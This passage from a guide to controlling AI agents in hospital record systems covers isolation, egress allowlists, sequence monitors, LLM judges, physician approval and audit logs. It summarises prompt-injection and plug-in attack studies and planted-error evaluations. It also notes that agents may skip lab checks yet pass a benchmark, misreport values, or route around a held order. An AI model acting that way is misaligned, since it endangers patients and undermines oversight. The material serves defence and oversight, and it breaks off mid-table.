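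### Isolating the process

Isolation means running the agent in a confined environment, such as a container or virtual machine, that gives it only the files and programs for its current task. The operating system enforces these limits whatever the model outputs. The environment should hold no passwords and no other patients' records. The orchestrator should delete it when the task ends, which removes planted text that the agent might otherwise carry into the next session.

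In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose agents that run continuously on a user's computer. They ran 406 attack tasks against three platforms with five models, and planted marked credentials to detect leaks. Overall attack success rates ranged from 20% to 70%. Malicious plug-ins run inside the agent's main process with its full privileges, so the model's good behaviour cannot stop them. They succeeded every time on the platforms without added protection, whichever model was in use.

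A platform with additional security defences reduced successful attacks with GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, although part of the reduction came from removing features such as the plug-in loader. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already near 22% on every platform, and the defences barely helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on the hardened platform in two categories, including indirect injection. A hospital should therefore test the model and its environment together, and test them again when either changes.

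Machine-level isolation does not separate the physician's request from the faxed letter within the model's input. If an isolated agent follows instructions in the letter, it can still use every tool the hospital has given it.

### Allowing only listed destinations

An egress allowlist is a network rule that lets an agent's machine contact only approved destinations. For the discharge agent, the list could be very short:

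```
Allow   ehr.example.org       port 443
Allow   models.example.org    port 443
Deny    everything else
```

If planted text causes the agent to try to send the chart to an outside website, the firewall blocks the connection regardless of the model, the prompt or the wording of the attack. The firewall also stops some accidental leaks, such as a request to load an image from a link in an uploaded document.

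The firewall can't prevent misuse of a permitted connection. The agent could put one patient's diagnosis into another patient's appointment note, or send it through the hospital's own messaging system, and the traffic would still go to an approved address. The connector therefore has to apply its own restrictions to messages and writes. Broad entries also weaken the list of approved addresses. If a hospital allows an entire file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there to receive data.

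| Defence | What enforces it | Depends on the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and instructions | The model | Yes |
| Detector | A separate model or program | No, but it has to recognise the attack |
| Removing tools after an untrusted read | The connector | No |
| Separate reader and planner | The orchestrator | Not for the choice of actions, but the reader must report facts correctly |
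| Process isolation | The operating system | No |
| Egress allowlist | The firewall | No |

A hospital can use several of these controls together, as in the healthcare deployment that Maiti describes. To find out whether a combination works, it needs to measure more than the number of attacks that succeed. *DefenseComposer* (2026) records three results separately: whether the attacker's exact goal was met, whether the agent finished the user's task, and which of the agent's tool calls changed anything. The record of tool calls reveals attacks that stop halfway, but it can't identify an attack by itself, because a follow-up booking would use the same tool whether the physician or an attacker wanted it.

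A false clinical statement, such as a wrong usual dose of potassium in a referral letter, is hard for all of these defences to catch because it contains no command and doesn't require the agent to contact an outside server or use an extra tool. Checking the order against the dosing rule and the patient's kidney function is more likely to catch the error.

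## Checks before an agent's change takes effect

The discharge agent has read a potassium level of 3.1 and written an order for 40 milliequivalents. Before the order reaches the pharmacy, fixed code can check its format, its values and the steps that led to it. A second language model can then review the agent's work, and a physician can approve or reject the order. Running the code first makes sense because the code takes almost no time and a physician's attention is scarce.

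| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and codes | A missing dose, or a drug code that doesn't exist | A valid code for the wrong drug |
| Rules on patient, dose and unit | An order for 400 milliequivalents | A normal dose for a patient whose kidney disease no rule covers |
| Rules on sequence | An order from an agent that never looked up the potassium level | A level that the agent looked up and then misreported |
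| Second model | A drug that doesn't fit the physician's request | Many misreported values |
| Person | An order that conflicts with what the physician knows about the patient | A plausible error in a draft she reads quickly |

### Formats, values and failed writes

Format checks in the connector matter because models that choose the right treatment can still fail to write a valid order. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested several models on *MedAgentBench*. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 93.7% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.3% and GPT-5.5 89.4%. Their own healthcare model, also called Cura 1T, completed 94.0%, compared with 84.7% for Kimi-K2.6, the general model they built it from.

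Kimi-K2.6 failed mainly when it wrote to the record. It often identified the right clinical action, but the server rejected the order because a required field was missing, a code was wrong or the contents didn't match the request. Much of its weakness was clerical, since one round of training on synthetic examples of such writes raised its success rate to 94.3%.

A rejected order does no direct harm, but the patient's potassium is still low. If the agent corrects the order and the server rejects it again, the connector should pass the task to a person.

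The other checks are still needed despite success rates above 90%, because most *MedAgentBench* tasks involve a single step. On the longer tasks in *PhysicianBench*, even the best model failed more than half the time. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, half of the graded steps the models failed there concerned clinical reasoning and 19% concerned carrying out an action. A format check can't detect flawed reasoning if the resulting order is well formed.

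Rules that check the values in an order catch slightly more errors. Fixed code can recalculate the dose from the laboratory's own figure and reject any dose other than 40 milliequivalents. It can also send the order to a pharmacist if the patient's kidney function is below a set limit or she takes a drug that raises potassium. These rules catch only the dangers that someone has thought to write a rule for.

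### Rules on sequence

An order can be correct in every field even if the agent never looked up the patient's potassium level. To catch the missing lookup, the connector has to keep a history of the session and check each new action against it.

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor that works this way. They designed it for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One of their rules covers uses of personal data that depend on consent, such as marketing, and blocks the action unless the person consented to that purpose earlier in the session. The same form of rule works for potassium, with a laboratory result in place of the consent:

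```
For all i:
  order(e_i, p, potassium)
    implies there is some j < i such that
      result(e_j, p, potassium, s, t)
      and s is "final", "amended" or "corrected"
      and time(e_i) - t <= 12 hours
```

The agent submits the order in event `e_i`, and the EHR returned a result in an earlier event `e_j`. The patient `p` must be the same in both. The result's status is `s`, and `t` is when staff took the blood sample. The 12-hour limit is an example, and a hospital's pharmacists would choose their own.

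The monitor only has to look backwards. Kahani and colleagues use a logic in which ONCE means that something was true at some earlier point. In that notation, an order breaks the rule if:

```
order(p, potassium) AND NOT ONCE recent_result(p, potassium)
```

A short history shows how this works, with "recent" measured at the moment of the order:

```
08:55  Physician opens the discharge task for patient 123
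08:56  EHR returns potassium 3.1, final, sampled 06:10, patient 123
08:57  EHR returns the medication list for patient 123
08:58  Agent submits 40 mEq potassium chloride, patient 123   -> allowed
```

The monitor would block the order if the 08:56 event were missing, if the result belonged to another patient, or if the sample had been taken three weeks earlier. The rule has to use the time the sample was taken, because an agent can read an old result at any time.

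The evidence must also come from the EHR. Kahani and colleagues record consent only when the application's own consent form supplies it, so typing "I already consented" has no effect. Likewise, the agent's statement that the potassium is 3.1 shouldn't count as a lab result.

The status matters because FHIR keeps records that are no longer valid. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that an observation marked "entered-in-error" is not a negative result, and that a medication order doesn't show that the patient received the drug. A rule against giving potassium twice would therefore have to check the record of doses given as well as the orders.

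Language models handle these statuses unreliably, a problem that code reading the status field avoids. In the main test by Cuturrufo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna had to answer questions about completed visits and cite the right records. It succeeded on 40.7% of tasks, and on 51.3% when the instructions explained how FHIR marks a completed visit. But with that explanation, the model was less likely to recognise when the chart held too little evidence for an answer, doing so in 29.3% of cases, down from 49.2%. Some of the correct answers without the explanation may have been luck, since a model also reports insufficient evidence when its search fails.

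Kahani and colleagues tested their monitor on four agents, including a medical one modelled on *MedAgentBench*, and gave each agent 400 dialogues designed to make it break the rules. When the monitor had correct labels for the data in each message, it blocked every violation and no legitimate request, which mainly confirms that they programmed the rules correctly. The comparison with Microsoft's Presidio is more informative. Presidio scans each message separately for personal data, and it stopped few of the actions that lacked consent because a single message doesn't show what happened earlier.

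The monitor did worse with imperfect labels. It let through up to 12% of violations when the researchers removed 10% of the labels at random, and interfered with up to 16% of legitimate dialogues when they added wrong labels at the same rate. The potassium rule depends less on such labels because laboratory results already carry codes. But if a laboratory files potassium under a local code that the connector doesn't recognise, the monitor will block a proper order. Each check took a median of 1.8 microseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

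The rule as written would still allow an order for a patient whose potassium is 5.0, so it must also require a level below 3.5. It also can't catch an order the agent should have placed but didn't, because it runs only when the agent submits an order. A separate rule can run when the agent closes the task. If the history contains a potassium level below 3.5 but no order and no recorded reason for leaving it untreated, the connector alerts the physician.

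### Identical inputs, different orders

These checks have to run on every order, even for a task the agent has completed correctly before, because an agent can place different orders when it repeats a task with identical inputs. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this in 1,000 runs of 50 *MedAgentBench* tasks by two small, compressed models.

At the higher randomness setting, the larger model placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, but in 26 of them it did so on only some runs. Those 26 tasks had 72 runs without an order, and in 61 of these the agent simply declared that it had finished. Some of these runs may have been correct, since a few types of task require an order only if a laboratory value is low or out of date. A check that examines only submitted orders would miss any that were wrong.

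The benchmark's score also didn't capture many of the differences. In 22 of the 43 tasks, it recorded the same failure on all five runs although the agent had ordered different things. But when an agent passed a task on every run, its orders differed only in the wording of a label, if at all. The models passed only 18% to 31% of their runs, so the study shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, but not that the much stronger models tested by Chen and colleagues would vary in the same way.

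The finding still means that a hospital's connector should store the exact order that passed the checks and submit that copy once the physician signs it. If the connector instead has the model write the order again, the pharmacy may receive a dose that nobody approved.

### Review by a second model

A second language model, which researchers call a judge, can check things that no written rule covers, such as whether a referral fits the physician's request. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how well judges detect errors in an agent's work, using *MedAgentBench* tasks and 15 extra tasks on replacing potassium or magnesium.

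Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts based on the benchmark's solutions. She made 416 copies with one planted error each. The errors included tenfold changes in dose, orders for the wrong patient and potassium orders with the laboratory check deleted. Another 60 copies had harmless edits. Six openly available models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged every run under eight combinations of evidence and instructions, which gave 32,112 verdicts.

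A judge that flags every run as unsafe would catch every error and be useless. To avoid rewarding this, Ghafouri compared each faulty run with its correct original and calculated a score called paired discrimination:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flagged only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flagged only the correct one. If a judge is given 60 pairs and flags only the faulty run in 45 and only the correct run in 3, its score is (45 − 3) ÷ 60, or 0.70. The other 12 pairs, in which it flags both runs or neither, count only toward n. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that flags every run scores 0.

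The evidence a judge received made the largest difference. The table gives average results when Ghafouri told the judges to examine each step.

| Evidence shown | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changed the final answer | Correct runs flagged | Most dangerous errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% | 21% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% | 0% |
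| Also the EHR's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. This was unavoidable when both runs gave the same answer, because the judges received identical text. They still flagged 56% of correct runs when told to assess the task as a whole.

Adding the EHR's responses to the tool calls raised the overall score by 0.39. The gain was larger for misreported laboratory values, at 0.64, because a judge needs the true value to notice a false one. Adding the agent's reasoning did not raise the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18. A hospital should therefore give its judge the tool calls and the EHR's responses, but not the agent's reasoning.

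Ghafouri also compared a majority vote of the judges with the benchmark's grader and a rule-based checker. The grader needs a reference answer, so it isn't available for live work. The table shows the share of planted errors each method caught when the judges had all the evidence.

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
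| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Action that contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
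| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because the final order was the same as in the correct run. An agent that guesses the right potassium dose therefore passes the benchmark. The rule checker caught all 38, which is good evidence for using rules to check the sequence of steps.

Together, the rule checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the planted errors. The rules missed every wrong code and most wrong units, but the judges caught all of these, and the rules caught the contradicted results and unsubmitted actions that the judges missed. The dozen or so errors that escaped both must have been misreported values. In the discharge case, for example, the agent might tell the physician that the potassium is 3.1 when the record has 4.1.

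Ghafouri selected the correct runs partly because they had passed the rule checker, so the study behind the 97% figure can't show how often the checker would block proper orders. The study was also limited to short tasks and to one error per faulty run, and no clinicians reviewed the harm levels.

Adding more judges or using a medical one didn't help much. Combining all six raised the score only from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same errors. MedGemma, a model trained on medical material, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

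Judges sometimes passed a run even after identifying an error. In a sample of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine had explanations that mentioned a contradiction between the reported value and the record. To address this, a connector could require the judge to list every discrepancy in a fixed format, then use ordinary code to determine which ones block an order.

Judges also have trouble noticing missing information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs for comparing a clinical note with the consultation transcript. It used a different paired score, on which 0.5 is chance. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when a note contained added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

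Ghafouri's judges caught nearly all the skipped laboratory checks, probably because the *MedAgentBench* task specified which check to expect. A consultation comes with no list of what the note should contain. Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but their two versions of this method still found only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. For a potassium order, the hospital can write the list of what to check, which might include the latest potassium level, kidney function, allergies and drugs that raise potassium.

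Changing a judge's instructions can greatly change how much it flags. In Fox and colleagues' *One note in three* (2026), an audit of notes from three commercial AI scribes, two models tried to refute possible errors that earlier passes had found. Changing only the wording of their instructions changed the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that changes its judge's prompt should therefore measure the judge's missed errors and false alarms again before relying on it.

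### Missed errors and false alarms in one day

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a hospital's agents propose 2,000 actions a day and 1% of them contain an error, which makes 20 faulty actions and 1,980 correct ones. Each hospital would have to measure its own error rate.

Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges in Ghafouri's study, caught 85% of errors and flagged 3% of correct runs. At those rates it would catch 17 of the 20 errors and raise 59 false alarms, so only 17 of its 76 warnings, or 22%, would be real. Ghafouri gives 25% for the same error rate, and rounding would explain the difference. If 5% of actions were faulty, the share of real warnings would be 63%.

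Other judges in the study made different trade-offs:

| Judge | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 19 | 1 | 277 | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17 | 3 | 59 | 22% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 14 | 6 | 20 | 42% |

By these figures, switching from Gemma to gpt-oss 120B would catch two more errors a day but raise 218 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile for drug orders, where a missed error can injure someone. For routine bookings, staff would probably start to dismiss the warnings. A hospital can use different judges or thresholds for drug orders and bookings.

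### Approval by a person

The agent submits the potassium order with the FHIR status `draft`, and the pharmacy doesn't act on it. When the physician signs, the EHR changes the status to `active`, records her name and the time, and sends the order to the pharmacy. The agent's account must not have permission to sign, or the agent could approve its own work.

A signature should apply to one exact version of the order. If anyone changes the dose afterwards, the EHR should require a new signature. If a new potassium result arrives while the draft is waiting, the EHR should show it to the physician and have the connector repeat its checks. The approval screen should take the potassium level and kidney results directly from the record, because a physician who sees only the agent's summary can't detect a misreported value. The automated checks in Ghafouri's study were most likely to miss this type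 of error.

Several studies support human review. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system interviewed actors playing patients and drafted messages to them, which physicians had to authorise. The physicians accepted 93.3% of the messages, with or without edits, and consistently corrected facts the system had made up.

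Clinicians also seem to choose the better drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 draft replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded. But a few subtle kinds of error, including failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

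Studies with planted errors are less reassuring. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician dealt with all four. Epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

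Wrong suggestions can also mislead experienced specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have taught the radiologists to trust the product. A hospital agent that usually works well could have the same effect.

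Training doesn't remove the problem. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a confident but wrong diagnosis from a language model made AI-trained physicians 14 percentage points less accurate than physicians without assistance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* appears to describe the same trial, but reports that the comparison group received error-free advice. If so, part of the gap reflects the benefit of good advice.

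The results may differ because only some of the reviewers already knew what the text should say. A clinician who checks a transcript of her own dictation remembers what she said, so a wrong word stands out. The physicians in Biro's experiment had no such memory to check the drafts against. A physician approving the potassium order will do better if she has just examined the patient than if she is covering 30 patients she has never met. The hospital should therefore send each draft to someone who knows the case.

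Telling reviewers to slow down and think isn't enough. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial with medical students in which a method of this kind failed to reduce diagnostic errors. A hospital can plant known errors in test drafts that the EHR will never release and count how many its reviewers catch. It can learn more from this than from the approval rate alone, because a 99% approval rate could mean that the agent is excellent or that physicians have stopped reading the drafts.

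*Complementary Vulnerabilities* also argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first. In the example above, Gemma missed three errors a day. Suppose physicians also reviewed all 2,000 actions. If they missed two thirds of those three errors, as in Biro's experiment, two a day would reach patients or other systems. The number would be closer to three if physicians tend to miss the same errors as Gemma.

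Reviewing everything would also take almost 17 hours a day, assuming 2,000 daily approvals at 30 seconds each. People who work through hundreds of harmless bookings are likely to pay less attention to the one dangerous order.

### Tiers of action

A hospital can sort an agent's proposed actions by possible harm and by how easily staff can reverse them, so that reviewers can focus on the ones that need their attention. Ghafouri's four harm levels, which draw on an established scale for medication errors, are a reasonable starting point. They run from no plausible effect on the patient to permanent injury or death. They don't cover reversibility or financial harm, so the tiers proposed here add both.

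| Tier | Health record | Scheduling | Finance | Checks before the action takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect until someone uses it | Draft a discharge summary | Suggest three free slots | Suggest billing codes | Format and patient |
| 2. Takes effect, but is easy to reverse | Add a reminder to a physician's task list | Book a routine visit in a free slot | Put an unsent claim on hold | All fixed rules, with staff reviewing a sample afterwards |
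| 3. Could cause temporary harm, or is costly to reverse | Order potassium tablets | Postpone a heart failure follow-up by two weeks | Send a claim to an insurer | All fixed rules, a second model and one person's approval |
| 4. Could cause lasting harm, or may be impossible to reverse | Order intravenous potassium | Cancel a chemotherapy session | Change a supplier's bank details | The agent gathers information, and a person makes the change |

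The tier should depend on the worst plausible outcome. Postponing a routine eye test is harmless for most patients, but postponing the discharge patient's follow-up could mean nobody notices her potassium falling again. The tier should also depend on the number of actions. Moving one routine visit belongs in tier 2, but moving 200 at once should require approval, because a mistake would take the clerks days to repair.

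Ordinary code in the connector should assign the tier from the type of action, the patient's record and the amount of money involved. If the model chose the tier, text planted in a letter could cause it to treat a payment as routine. Any action the code can't classify should go to a person.

A hospital may want to move an action to a lower tier after the agent has performed well. Suppose staff carefully audit 500 randomly chosen bookings and find no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (three divided by 500). That may be acceptable for routine visits, but the same evidence would be too weak for potassium orders, where that rate would mean six faulty orders per thousand. Approvals by busy staff shouldn't count as audits, because many of the physicians in Biro's experiment approved faulty drafts.

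### When a check is unavailable

Every check will sometimes fail to run. The laboratory system may be down for maintenance, the second model may take too long to respond, or the physician may be in surgery. The connector then has to either block the action (failing closed) or let it proceed (failing open). Kahani and colleagues advise failing closed when a monitor can't identify the kind of data an action involves.

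The fixed rules should fail closed on any action that changes a live system. If the connector can't reach the laboratory system, it can't confirm a recent potassium result, so it should hold the order. A timeout must never count as a pass. The connector should tell the agent that the order is on hold, so the agent doesn't report it as placed or look for another way to submit it.

Blocking the agent must not prevent treatment, since the patient still has low potassium. The connector should alert the physician at once and show which check is missing. She can then phone the laboratory for the result and enter the order herself through the EHR's normal screens. Staff need to practise this occasionally so that they can still work without the agent during a long outage.

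It is less serious for the second model to be unavailable if a person will review the action anyway. The potassium order can go to the physician with a clear notice that no model has reviewed it. Routine bookings in tier 2 don't depend on the second model, so they can continue. A claim can usually wait until the model is available again. If the insurer's deadline is close, a billing clerk can check the claim by hand.

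If the approver is absent, the order or claim should remain a draft, and the system should never treat the lack of a reply as approval. After a set time, perhaps 30 minutes for a potassium order and a day for a claim, the system should pass the draft to a named substitute.

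## Action logging

Suppose the physician signs the order for 40 milliequivalents of potassium, a nurse gives the tablets, and the patient's next blood test shows a dangerously high level of 6.2. The agent may have misread a result, the physician may have approved a bad draft, or something else may have raised the potassium. To find out, investigators need answers to seven questions:

- Which agent acted, and which version of the model did it use?
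- For whom was it acting?
- Which patient's record did it change?
- What evidence did it have?
- Which permission allowed the action?
- Who approved the order?
- What changed in the record?

### Four kinds of log

Records of an agent's actions are usually spread over four logs. The EHR's access log lists who opened or changed each chart. The connector's log lists the agent's tool calls and the replies. The model trace contains everything the model received and wrote during a task. The finance system's audit trail lists who created, altered and released each claim or payment.

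| Log | What it shows about the discharge | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EHR access log | An account drafted an order for patient 123, and the physician signed it | The text that led the agent to choose that dose |
| Connector log | The order as the agent submitted it, the checks it passed and the EHR's reply | Anything the agent did by another route |
| Model trace | The results, notes and instructions the model received, and its output | Whether the EHR stored the order |
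| Financial audit trail | Who prepared the claim, who released it and any change in the amount | The clinical evidence for the billing codes |

To join the logs, the orchestrator can create an identifier, such as `discharge-8841`, when the physician opens the task and attach it to every step. Each request also needs its own identifier, since one task can involve dozens of requests. Web software often sends the request identifier in the `X-Request-Id` header. *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, a set of templates from IHE, which writes guides to using health data standards, recommends that audit records include this value so that investigators can match the sender's record of a request with the server's.

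The older formats don't carry this header, but they have their own identifiers. An HL7 version 2 message has a control number, which the acknowledgement repeats. A claim on form 837 carries the hospital's own claim number, which the insurer returns with the payment details on form 835. The connector can store these numbers beside the task identifier.

HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* recommends that every system involved in an event record it, even though this produces duplicates, because a missing or conflicting record can reveal a security problem. If the EHR has an order from the discharge agent that doesn't appear in the connector's log, someone may have used the agent's token outside the connector. If the connector sent an order that doesn't appear in the EHR's log, the order probably never arrived.

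### When an agent uses a clinician's login

If the agent operates the EHR's screens with the physician's password, the access log might look like this:

```
08:58:02  physician-417  drafted order  patient 123
09:07:49  physician-417  signed order   patient 123
```

In the EHR's log, the physician appears to have written the order herself and signed it nine minutes later. If she says she never chose the dose, the log contains nothing to support her. Unusually fast clicks may suggest that software was at work, but a slow agent leaves no such clue.

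The larger problem comes when the hospital discovers a fault in the agent. Suppose a new model version sometimes takes an old potassium result for today's. The hospital has to find every order that version drafted and check each patient. With separate identities, this is a simple search:

```
08:58:02  discharge-agent, model record 7, for physician-417  drafted order  patient 123
09:07:49  physician-417                                       signed order   patient 123
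```

With a shared login, staff would have to review every order by every physician who used the agent.

A similar loss occurs when agents call one another in a chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* criticises existing permission systems for reducing the chain to one member, usually the most recent caller. If the discharge agent asks a scheduling agent to book the follow-up visit, a log that names only the scheduling agent omits the discharge agent and the physician. Each entry therefore needs to list the whole chain in order.

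### FHIR's two kinds of record

FHIR has two resources for logging actions. An AuditEvent records an event, such as a read, a login or a refused request. A Provenance record describes how a piece of data was created, including who wrote it and from what sources. One HL7 guide links each entry in a patient's record to an AuditEvent, and each new or changed entry to a Provenance record as well.

According to HL7's *Resource Provenance*, the application that makes a change prepares the Provenance record, while the AuditEvent often comes from the system that receives the request. The Provenance record for the potassium order therefore comes from the agent's side. The connector should fill it in from its own session history, because a model could cite a laboratory result that it never fetched. Even then, its list of sources shows only which records the model received, not which ones influenced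 the dose.

IHE's templates specify what an AuditEvent should contain for each kind of request. IHE still classes the latest version, from October 2025, as a trial. The templates for access tokens copy the user's identifier, the application's client ID and the token's identifier into the AuditEvent, but even the most detailed version leaves out the scope. To learn which permission allowed the order, an investigator would have to look up the token on the authorisation server, which may no longer have a record of it. A connector can avoid this by adding the scope to its own entry.

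### Marking data that AI wrote

A clinician who later opens the chart won't normally see the audit log, so HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* adds a label to the data itself. Any resource that AI produced or altered, even in part, must carry the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). If the agent filled in only the dose, a second label can mark that one field.

The label for AI involvement doesn't show how much the AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. An order that the physician checked against the laboratory report has the same label as one she signed without reading. A Provenance record can add the model, its instructions, the patient data it received and the person who verified its work, but HL7 makes this record optional, so its absence doesn't mean that no AI was involved.

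The label could still limit the spread of errors. If an agent enters a wrong diagnosis, the next agent's connector can use the label to distinguish it from diagnoses entered by a physician and request confirmation before the diagnosis goes on a claim.

HL7 put the guide to a ballot in January 2026, and a later build is labeled the first trial-use version. The guide still needs some polish, as HL7's sample Provenance record has a recording date a year earlier than the activity it describes. A hospital's log server should reject entries dated before the activity they record.

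### A complete record for the potassium order

The AuditEvent below follows IHE's sample for creating a resource and adds the model, the scope and the task. The connector writes it because the EHR cannot independently determine which model composed the order. The example leaves out the web addresses that identify each list of codes.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "id": "audit-90417",
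  "type": { "code": "rest" },
  "subtype": [{ "code": "create" }],
  "action": "C",
  "recorded": "2026-12-05T08:58:02-05:00",
  "outcome": "0",
  "purposeOfEvent": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "TREAT" }] }],
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "110153", "display": "Source Role ID" }] },
      "who": { "identifier": { "value": "discharge-agent" } },
      "requestor": false
    },
    {
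      "type": { "text": "AI model" },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/discharge-model/_history/7" },
      "requestor": false
    },
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "110152", "display": "Destination Role ID" }] },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/ehr-server" },
      "requestor": false
    },
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "INF", "display": "Informant" }] },
      "who": { "identifier": { "value": "physician-417" } },
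      "requestor": true,
      "policy": ["urn:example:token:c81f"]
    }
  ],
  "source": { "observer": { "reference": "Device/ehr-connector" } },
  "entity": [
    {
      "what": { "reference": "MedicationRequest/5520/_history/1" },
      "role": { "code": "4", "display": "Domain Resource" },
      "detail": [
        { "type": "scope", "valueString": "patient/MedicationRequest.c" }
      ]
    },
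    {
      "what": { "reference": "Patient/123" },
      "role": { "code": "1", "display": "Patient" }
    },
    {
      "what": { "identifier": { "value": "req-8841-05" } },
      "name": "X-Request-Id"
    },
    {
      "what": { "identifier": { "value": "discharge-8841" } },
      "name": "Task"
    }
  ]
}
```

In FHIR's audit records, "agent" means any participant, including people and servers. The `type`, `subtype` and `action` fields identify a web request that created something, and an outcome of 0 means it succeeded. `TREAT` means the purpose is treatment. The connector should take that purpose from the type of task, not from the model. The `source` field identifies the system that wrote the entry.

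The model's entry points to version 7 of a Device record, which describes the AI system. The hospital should create a new version whenever the developer changes the model or its instructions. Otherwise the log will show the same agent before and after a change that altered its behaviour.

This AuditEvent covers the draft. When the physician signs it, the EHR writes an AuditEvent for the signature, and the connector can write this Provenance record:

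```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{ "reference": "MedicationRequest/5520/_history/2" }],
  "recorded": "2026-12-05T09:07:50-05:00",
  "reason": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "AIAST" }] }],
  "agent": [
    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "author" }] },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/discharge-model/_history/7" },
      "onBehalfOf": { "reference": "Practitioner/417" }
    },
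    {
      "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "verifier" }] },
      "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/417" }
    }
  ],
  "entity": [
    { "role": "source", "what": { "reference": "Observation/potassium-7731/_history/1" } },
    { "role": "source", "what": { "reference": "Observation/kidney-7732/_history/1" } },
    { "role": "derivation", "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/prompt-8841" } }
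  ]
}
```

Together, the two records cover the investigators' questions:

| Question | Where to look | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and model? | AuditEvent, first two participants | `discharge-agent`, with the model in version 7 of its Device record |
| For whom? | AuditEvent, participant marked as requestor | Physician 417 |
| Which patient? | AuditEvent, entity with the role "Patient" | Patient 123 |
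| What evidence? | Provenance, `entity` | One potassium result, one kidney result and the stored prompt |
| Which permission? | AuditEvent, `policy` and `scope` | Token c81f, with permission to create prescriptions for this patient |
| Who approved? | Provenance, `verifier` | Physician 417 |
| What changed? | Both records, links to the order | Version 1 is the draft and version 2 is the signed order |

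The version number at the end of each link identifies which version of the record the agent used. If the laboratory later corrects the potassium result from 3.1 to 4.1, a link without a version number leads to the corrected value, and the agent seems to have ignored a normal result. The link to version 1 still leads to 3.1, the figure available when the agent acted.

### Detecting changes to the log

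A log is poor evidence if someone can alter it unnoticed. The first protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. HL7 says servers generally shouldn't accept updates or deletions of AuditEvents, the audit log entries in its FHIR standard. A server that follows this rule blocks changes through FHIR, but an administrator with access to the underlying database may still be able to make them.

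A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns an entry of any length into a short fingerprint, and each new fingerprint depends on both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub>, entry<sub>n</sub>)

Real systems use a function such as SHA-256. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 100.

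| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | After someone changes the dose to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
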